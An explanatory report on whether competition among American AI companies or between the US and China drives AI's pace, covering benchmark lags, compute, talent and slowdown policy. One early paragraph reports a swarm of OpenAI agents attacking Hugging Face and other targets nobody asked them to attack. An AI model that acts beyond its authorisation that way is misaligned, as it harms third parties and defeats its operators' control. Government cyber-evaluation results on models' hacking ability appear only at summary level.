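# Racing between AI companies and racing between nations: which drives AI development, and what that means for policy

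## The two races and three ways to compare them

Two competitions shape the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the company race, AI developers within one country compete, most importantly a handful of American companies. In the national race, the United States and China compete, both as states and through their companies. People blame both races for the speed at which AI advances, but disagree about which contributes more. The answer matters for policy because a law that slowed every American company equally would relieve much of the pressure of the company race, but might weaken the United States' position against China.

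### The competitors and what they hope to win

The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, through its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. The Chinese developers are technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok) and younger companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The Chinese companies' AI businesses are much smaller than the American ones. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, put the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. No third country is close to the United States and China. *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, published by The Economist in July 2026, ranked American and Chinese models ahead of all others.

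Companies compete for customers, capital and talent, and each helps to win the others. Revenue from customers and money from investors pay for the chips and researchers that produce the next model, which attracts customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100 billion by the time The Economist wrote, and in November 2026 Anthropic held the biggest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Companies with more money also pay researchers more. Chinese laboratories offer roughly an eighth of an American salary, according to the governance researcher Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

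Governments want economic, military and political power. The Trump administration predicted in its 2025 AI Action Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote and dispute that prediction in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They think a lead in AI is worth having but too short-lived to count as winning. The political benefit is influence over countries that build no leading models of their own. In July 2026, China signed up 29 countries, not including the United States, to a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). A government can also gain influence over countries that depend on its AI by threatening to cut off their access.

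The two races overlap in the market. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Airbnb and Siemens have experimented with Chinese models. An American developer may lose such a customer to a Chinese developer. That loss is commercial, but it belongs to the national race because American law has little control over how fast the Chinese developer builds its next model.

### Why speed can cost safety

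Businesses ordinarily compete on speed, but this becomes a special problem in AI when a careless product would harm everyone, including the careful competitors. In the incident most often cited in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also counts Anthropic among the companies that have had similar but less severe incidents.

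A company that spent an extra month testing for such faults would alone lose sales and competitive position, while the benefit would spread across the world. If a rival skipped the extra testing, much of the danger would remain. So each company has reason to test less than it would want all of them to test. OpenAI described itself as being in this position after it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. It said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories hold to comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

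Governments can reason the same way. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has argued that the risk of moving too slowly on military AI outweighs the risk of imperfect alignment, in which an AI system's goals do not quite match those of the people in charge of it. If both governments think this, each will accept more danger than it would without a rival.

Companies do have some selfish reason to be careful, because some of the harms they cause fall on them through lawsuits or lost customers. Amodei also believes that competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On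 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi builds on that concession to argue that a company that races to set a good example induces others to race as well. Both effects could be real, and neither essay measures which is larger.

### The vocabulary

The **frontier** is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier company is one whose best model is at or near it. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in early 2026, was a frontier model because of its skill at tasks with national-security consequences. A Chinese model that matches it months later will be just as dangerous, but it will not be at the frontier if American developers have built more capable models by then.

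**Compute** means the chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run models. A company can train a model on Nvidia processors, then use the same machines to answer customers' questions. Anyone trying to slow a rival tends to start with compute, because chips are physical goods that a government can count and can stop at a border more easily than ideas.

**Lead time**, or lag, is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same capability. Measured by release dates, OpenAI's lead time over DeepSeek was four months for models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that the true lead may be longer than the public one, because American companies often use their best models internally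 for months before release while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. If the leader stopped work, a follower that learns from the leader's products would have less to learn from, so its catch-up time, the time it would take to draw level, could be longer than its lag.

R1 is also an **open-weight model**, meaning that its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can download R1, run it and modify it. ChatGPT users, by contrast, send their questions to OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI can refuse to answer. Most leading Chinese AI companies publish the parameters of their best models.

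**Pacing** means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Delaying the public release of a finished model doesn't slow the growth of capabilities if the company keeps building, so ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing.

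**Recursive self-improvement** is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. For example, a developer could use a model that programs well to write and test the software for the next model. That model would arrive sooner, program better and be used to build the one after it. The process matters to both races because it might turn a small lead into a large one. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, arguing that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would soon become the limit. Amodei has proposed that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors.

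### Three tests

To say that one race "dominates" the other can mean at least three things.

One way to compare the two races is by closeness, meaning which rival is the fewest months behind the leader. This is the easiest of the three comparisons to settle but by itself the least useful, since a rival can be close without causing anyone to change plans.

Another way to compare the two races is to ask which one causes companies and governments to move faster than they otherwise would, or to skip precautions they would otherwise take. Evidence comes from their conduct, such as a hurried launch, a shortened test or a rule that a government withdraws. It also comes from the reasons people give, but these deserve less trust, because an executive who fears a domestic competitor will find it more dignified to cite China. Arbel and Tokson observe that the race with China may put real pressure on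 a laboratory or may give it a convenient excuse for neglecting safety.

The third way to compare the two races is to ask whether either one would still prevent a slowdown if the other were settled. This comparison matters most to someone designing a policy. Nobody can observe the answer directly, because neither race has been settled, so it has to come from argument and estimates.

A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. Alder and Birch are companies in the same country, and Birch is one month behind Alder. Cedar, a foreign company, is eight months behind Alder. All three advance at the same speed.

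By closeness the company race dominates, since Birch is seven months nearer to Alder than Cedar is.

Suppose Alder's managers are considering a six-week pause to repair their safeguards. Birch would go from a month behind to about two weeks ahead, while Cedar would still be six and a half months behind. If the managers refused, they would be refusing because of Birch. But a minister in the same country, considering a law that would stop both companies for those six weeks, would only need to worry about Cedar, not about which of the two companies is first. The test of decisions therefore identifies the race between companies as the one that matters to Alder, and the race between nations as the one that matters to the government.

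For the test of obstacles, suppose first that the law passes and holds Alder and Birch to half speed. After a year they have made six months' worth of progress at the old pace and Cedar has made twelve, so Cedar is two months behind Alder. Cedar draws level after sixteen months and is four months ahead after two years. The national race would not block a one-year slowdown, provided that the government is content with any lead at all, but it would block a two-year one. Now suppose instead that Cedar's government reliably holds Cedar to half speed, and Alder's country has no law for its own companies. If Alder slows to half speed and Birch does not, Birch catches up in two months, so the company race would block even a short slowdown.

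The case rests on two assumptions that are doubtful in the real dispute. The first is that Cedar keeps its speed when the leaders slow down. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers depend so heavily on following American ones that they would slow down too, and that the United States could therefore regulate without a deal with China. If so, the sixteen months would be longer. The second assumption is that the government is satisfied with any lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, none had a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". A government that holds this view would consider even six weeks too long.

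### What each answer implies for policy

If the race between companies is the obstacle to slowing down, the remedy is a rule that binds every frontier company in the country. A company that slows down alone loses its place to a domestic competitor, but a rule that slows them all can leave their ranking roughly unchanged.

If the foreign rival is the obstacle, a government can try to widen its lead before using any of it to slow down. It can restrict the sale of advanced chips, pursue smugglers, and make it harder for foreign developers to copy the outputs of its companies' models. In the invented case, each month added to Cedar's lag would allow two more months at half speed. A government can also widen the lead by pushing its own companies to go faster. Qian notes that advocates of a larger lead include this among their methods, along with recursive self-improvement. Going faster would sacrifice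 the caution that the lead was supposed to allow.

To slow down for longer than any lead it could build would last, a country needs an agreement with other states. Such an agreement would need strong verification or, as Kumari summarizes Amodei's view, terms so limited that breaking them would not bring an existential military advantage. The country would still need a domestic rule, because a government that promises other states a slower pace must be able to impose it on its own companies.

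### The dispute in autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when a reporter raised the idea with President Trump the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Within days he had called the campaign a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Congress was divided and did nothing, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). On November 30, Amodei's company tried again with his outline for legislation, and OpenAI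 with a proposal for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Some legislators wanted to go further. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Like Trump, Amodei holds that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, but he would use some of that lead to make the technology safer, while Trump has shown no wish to use any of it.

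## How close the leading companies are to one another

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were level, with Google about two and a half months behind them. Meta and xAI had been about half a year behind on September 1. These figures come from test scores, and converting scores into months adds error.

### From test scores to months

Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because it starts out too hard for any model and ends up too easy for the best ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks (41 in one edition) into a single score per model, called the **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI).

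A plain average would be unfair, since few models have taken every benchmark and some have taken mostly easy ones. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using the models that took several benchmarks to work out which are harder. A model with capability C should get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

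$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here a measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and C is the model's ECI. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The ECI scale is arbitrary, so Epoch set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

Dividing a gap in points by the rate at which the best score is rising converts the gap into months. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It has also published an estimate of about 15 points a year, counted from April 2024. At these rates, a one-point gap equals 24 to 26 days.

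Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Epoch scored them 164 and 166 respectively, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At 14 to 15 points a year, that gap put Anthropic 1.6 to 1.7 months behind, or about seven weeks. Anthropic had caught up seven weeks later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra together at the top with 169.

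Astra's score rose three points because Epoch re-estimates all its scores as new results come in, not because the model improved. In the October edition, Fable 5.1 stood at 166, and the gap between the two models had grown from two points to three, or from seven weeks to about eleven. Comparing scores from different editions can therefore show a lead that never existed.

### How much error there is

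Gaps of two or three points are smaller than the error in the scores. In Epoch's data of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals five and a half months of progress. OpenAI's best model in the same data, GPT-5.5 Pro, has 161.7 points and nearly the same interval, so it is impossible to tell from these scores which model was better.

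The scores of the best models also depend on how Epoch treats perfect benchmark results. Under the formula above, only an infinitely capable model would score exactly 100 percent, so Epoch has to count a perfect result as slightly below 100 percent. Tim H (2026) finds in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of adjustment affects the index. Epoch adopted the Bayesian method in 2026 to estimate uncertainty better and to compare pairs of models directly, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

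Some critics doubt that ECI points are all the same size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If points differ in size, dividing by 14 gives the wrong number of months.

One can avoid that problem by measuring the time between the day the leader first reached the follower's score and the day the follower released its model. This only requires the index to rank models correctly. However, scores rise in jumps, so a tiny difference in score can change the measured lag a lot. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, which scored 155.16 points, on August 5, 2026. OpenAI had passed that score exactly six months earlier with GPT-5.3 Codex, but its previous record, from December, was only 0.09 points below Muse Spark 1.2's score. If Muse Spark 1.2 had scored a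 tenth of a point less, Meta's lag would have been almost eight months.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The table gives both measures for each American company's best model, using Epoch's data from September 1. The months based on points are calculated at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model and its release in 2026 | ECI (90% interval) | Months behind, by points | Months behind, by dates |
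|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Leader | Leader |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.7 | Led when released |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 13 | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, August 12 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, August 5 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The lags in months estimated from points probably understate how far behind the three followers are, because Fable 5 was nearly three months old by then and both leaders released a stronger model within days. The margin of error is large here too. If the errors in two models' scores are independent, Google's lag could be anywhere from about one to eight months.

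Google then closed most of its gap with the leaders in a single release. Its best model in early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157 in the October edition, 12 points or about ten months behind the leaders. Google gave partners a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30 and released it to the public on October 13. Argon scored 166, which cut the lag to two and a half months. Google had not published a record-breaking model since November 2025, and from March to September 2026 it released mostly its smaller Flash models, so its public scores in those months were a poor guide to what it could build.

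### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top spot changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

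Companies trade places less often than every seven weeks, because these counts are of models, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own older ones. In Epoch's September data, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. OpenAI had the best public model on about 80 percent of the days in that period, including one stretch of seven months. Google led twice, for 16 days and for 23 days. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading company between GPT-4 and a later record of 174 points.

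OpenAI's rivals could be close behind even during its long spells at the top. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models, and OpenAI's scored 1.2 points higher, a lead of about a month. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on April 23, Anthropic's best entry in the table was almost six points lower, a lag of five months, but Anthropic took the lead 47 days later.

### What public scores miss

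The table overstated Anthropic's lag that April, at five months, because it omitted the company's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model that month and let selected partners use it to find and fix software flaws before any public release. On Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165 and GPT-5.5 scored 162, so Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in at least one important field while the public table showed it well behind.

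Companies also keep finished models to themselves for months, as ChinaTalk pointed out, and outsiders cannot score those models. Managers at rival companies therefore have to guess how far the others have got, and a manager who fears a hidden model may hurry even when public scores put their own company comfortably ahead.

Restricted releases also make it unclear which release date to count. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organizations and promised it to all paying users within days. Partners had Argon two weeks before the public did, which is a large share of a seven-week lead. Some models never reach the general public: OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers.

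A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Lee separated the subjects and found that Astra had set a record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. That lead amounts to about two and a half months, even though Astra ranks higher overall. Software engineering may be the more important subject for the race, because recursive self-improvement depends on it.

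Scores also don't show how much computing power and money a company has for future work. Google controls more AI computing power than anyone else, largely through chips of its own design, according to an April 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Google and Meta can also fund AI from their advertising businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and on income from their models. A company with plenty of chips and money can survive a bad year, so its lag at the end of that year is a poor guide to how it will do in the next.

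### Whether only two companies are left in the race

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the blogger Alberto cited benchmark scores and revenue to argue that two American companies dominated progress at the frontier and that the others would find it hard to catch up. The scores supported his argument at the time. Either OpenAI or Anthropic had held the lead since December 2025, and every other American company was at least four months behind.

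His prediction failed within weeks in Google's case, when Argon matched Fable 5.1, Anthropic's best model at the start of September. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to take first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The index is a separate scorecard that Anthropic and Google both cite.

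The claim is better supported in the case of Meta and xAI. Neither has set a record in Epoch's data since GPT-4, and both were about six months behind on September 1. Google's recovery suggests they could still catch up, but they would need a similar jump.

The number of contenders limits what OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on by themselves. If both had stopped in October while Google continued at the frontier's usual pace, Google would have closed its three-point gap in about eleven weeks.

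### The race among Chinese companies

Chinese companies are at least as close to one another. In Epoch's September data, the best Chinese model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 157.3 points. Alibaba's best model had 156.4, DeepSeek's 155.2, Zhipu's 152.0 and MiniMax's 147.8. The data include no models from ByteDance or Tencent, so the index may be missing another strong competitor.

These gaps are best converted into months using the Chinese leaders' own rate of progress. The best Chinese score rose from 139.7 in January 2025, with DeepSeek's R1, to 157.3 in July 2026, or about one point a month. At that rate, Alibaba was about a month behind Moonshot, DeepSeek two months, Zhipu five and MiniMax nearly ten. All of them were also chasing American models, which Epoch AI found to have been seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average since 2023.

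The lead has changed hands more often in China than in America. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the top Chinese score passed between DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu ten times, while the American lead changed company three times. Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot each took first place in China in the three weeks from March 31, 2026. Several of these changes were by less than half a point, which is far too little to prove that one model was better than another, but they show that no Chinese company had a clear lead. Kimi K3 was almost four points ahead of any other Chinese model when it appeared in July, and Alibaba closed most of that gap in 17 days.

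Companies in both countries also release new models often. Nikkei counted 16 launches by ten leading Chinese companies in September 2026, according to NDTV, which put the total for the five main American companies at 10 to 12 or more. The American figure includes updates and variants, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. On these numbers, American companies released more models on average, and China's total was higher because it had more competitors.

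A Chinese developer that considers pausing therefore faces the same problem as an American one. The leading Chinese developers improve by about 1.4 points in six weeks, which is more than Moonshot's lead over Alibaba.

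## How far China is behind the United States

On most broad tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 were six to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap was as short as four months on some cybersecurity tests, and it rises to about nine months when estimates include models that American companies have not released. Analysts also report gaps of 2 or 3 percent, but these depend on the test's scale and don't measure time.

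### The estimates in months

Epoch AI calculated its seven-month average by measuring the lag for each day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model's score on that day and counts how long ago the best American model last scored at that level or below, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 months to 14 months, with the longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

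In 2026 the lag grew sharply when new American models came out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on April 20, according to a table Epoch AI published that spring. The first American model above that score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was then five months old. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which left Kimi K2.6 7.8 points behind, or more than six months at the usual rate of 14 points a year. On September 1, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points, or four and a half months, behind Claude Fable 5. Two days later GPT-6 Astra came out with a score of 166, and the gap grew to seven and a half months.

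All these figures are based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis adds two months to account for finished models that American companies have not released publicly, which would raise Epoch's estimate of the gap from seven months to nine. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, and the true correction probably varies by skill. For example, the restricted Claude Mythos Preview was barely better than the public GPT-5.5 on a difficult programming test but far better at writing software exploits.

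Those two results come from US government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine benchmarks in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the new model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also sets the rules on Chinese access to American chips, so it isn't a disinterested judge. For the DeepSeek evaluation, however, it committed to a list of tests in advance rather than choosing them based on the results.

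The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a shorter lag in cybersecurity. On 70 narrow tests of hacking skill, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. Overall, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The lag was somewhat longer when the models had to carry out a long attack from beginning to end.

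The most recent figures come from autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts Chinese access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. The gap has been that long before, as in May 2024, but the 2026 estimates for released models are all eight months or less.

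| Estimate | Months behind | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Best public model of each country | Stops in December 2025 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | 4 on average | Best open-weight model with best closed model | Does not compare countries |
| CAISI, April 2026 | 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five fields | One Chinese model |
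| CAISI, July 2026 | 6 | GLM-5.2 with American models | Predates Kimi K3 |
| UK AISI, in Import AI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | Two Chinese open-weight models with closed models | Cybersecurity only |
| Epoch, in Tom's Hardware, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | Only two models |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | About 9 | Epoch's average plus unreleased American models | The addition is a personal estimate |

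The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026 and widened again in the autumn. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it came out in July, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By late November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models ahead of the best Chinese entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the widening may be due to changes in the index, because Artificial Analysis had since added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

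### Why some estimates are so much smaller

The smallest gaps come from tests in which people choose the answer they prefer. On the website Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index used those ratings to put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

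The percentage means very little, because only differences between ratings matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, its predictions would stay the same but the American lead would shrink to 1.6 percent. The difference of 39 points can be interpreted with the standard formula for such ratings:

$$P(\text{American answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

Voters would therefore prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. That is a small advantage, but many of voters' questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, and the vote then depends on tone and layout.

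The gap between the models is wider on difficult tasks. On CAISI's scale, which uses the same 400-point unit, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, giving it about three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model, giving it about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than nine times in ten.

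Tests that have become too easy also make the gap look small. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on problems from a university-run mathematics competition for high school students. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

The same problem affects an estimate that received a lot of attention in October. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It compared scores on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's best model had 83.4. Near the top of a 100-point scale, scores can only converge. The gap is larger when measured by points lost, since DeepSeek's model lost 18.9, which is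 14 percent more than the 16.6 Anthropic's lost. Applying Bloomberg's method to the Artificial Analysis scores from late November gives an American lead of 28 percent.

### Tuning to the test

Developers can also choose benchmarks that suit their models, or train for those they expect others to use. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated the lag at eight months using tests it chose itself. The difference was largest on tests DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private.

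Kimi K3 is a similar case. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In a preliminary joint assessment of its hacking skills, British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28 or 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests that it could break into small, poorly defended networks.

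These results don't prove that Chinese developers tune their models to benchmarks more than American developers do. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the practice as standard across the industry, with many companies buying training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It also describes GLM-5.3 as probably narrower than its American rivals, good at the tasks its developer worked on but weaker at others. A narrow model will look closest to the frontier on popular public benchmarks. Private tests therefore measure the gap better, and they support the longer estimates.

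### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Epoch's four-month figure measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. People often cite it in discussions of China, but some open-weight models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

The two comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese. The best Chinese model must be at least as good as the best Chinese open-weight model, so by the same method China's lag in those months was at most four months. The average of seven months covers a different period and was calculated differently. Over the same months the open-weight models were eight points behind, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year. American scores had risen unusually fast since November 2025, so Chinese models were matching a score that American models had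 reached only recently, even though the leaders were already well past it.

### Computing power, money and people

The United States has a much larger advantage in resources than in results. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

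A 16-fold advantage in compute gives the United States a lead of only about a year because capability rises with each doubling of compute, and 16-fold is four doublings. On IFP's figures, each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead, so China would narrow the gap by only that much if it halved its disadvantage from 16-fold to eight-fold.

IFP attributes the difference between 13 months and the measured lag to distillation, which it thinks shortens China's lag by about six and a half months. The remaining six and a half months is close to Epoch's average, but IFP based its calculation on Epoch's index, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. ChinaTalk also describes the evidence on distillation as scarce.

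American companies also spend far more on data centers and other equipment. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Some analysts estimate that Chinese spending is growing by more than 80 percent a year and American spending by about 76 percent. At those rates, China would not meaningfully narrow the gap within a decade.

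Money can't fully make up for a shortage of chips. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese customers in late 2026, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and if it succeeds, American restrictions will affect it less. But China is still well behind in advanced chips and memory.

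Chinese companies might compensate for their disadvantage in chips by using the ones they have more efficiently. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, credits some of China's progress to researchers who adapt models to Chinese hardware. ChinaTalk accepts that Chinese developers have made important advances in efficiency but doubts that they are advancing faster than American companies, which have more compute for experiments. American companies can also adopt any methods that Chinese developers publish, so DeepSeek's methods for training on fewer chips would save Anthropic chips too.

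### Supposed Chinese advantages

Many people in Washington believe that China is about to catch up, regardless of benchmark results. Qian examines several of their reasons and concludes that most have little bearing on frontier models.

Talent is one factor in the gap. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them stay there to work. Some famous researchers, including Moonshot's chief executive, have also returned. Qian replies that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Both accounts can be true, because the 100 researchers had already moved to America, and their choices don't show how many younger researchers never leave China. Qian's better argument is that a change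 in where researchers settle would take years to alter the frontier, whereas the slowdowns now under discussion would last months.

China also has more electricity, generating about twice as much as the United States. Qian objects that China has less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. The per-person objection is weak, because a data center needs spare capacity nearby, whatever the size of the population. Her stronger objection is that electricity is useful only to companies with chips to run on it, and China is short of chips. Plentiful electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips than an American company would tolerate, but it doesn't give them more of the best ones.

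Data, the third supposed advantage, helps China less than its huge population and extensive surveillance suggest. Chinese developers train their models mostly on the same internet as American developers do, and only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese. Platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their data, and Chinese companies have little reason to share with one another. General text also matters less than it did. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from such text, took 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and will take 7 percent in late 2026. The firm expects post-training, which teaches a model to carry out particular tasks, to rise from 5 percent to 55 percent over the same period. Post-training relies on specially made exercises, and China's industry for producing them is at an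 early stage.

Qian argues that these beliefs persist because people who fear losing to China notice the evidence that supports their fear, and mistake China's ambitions and raw resources for usable capability. This may be true of many of them, but it doesn't answer those who think frontier models are the wrong thing to compare.

### The case that deployment matters more than the frontier

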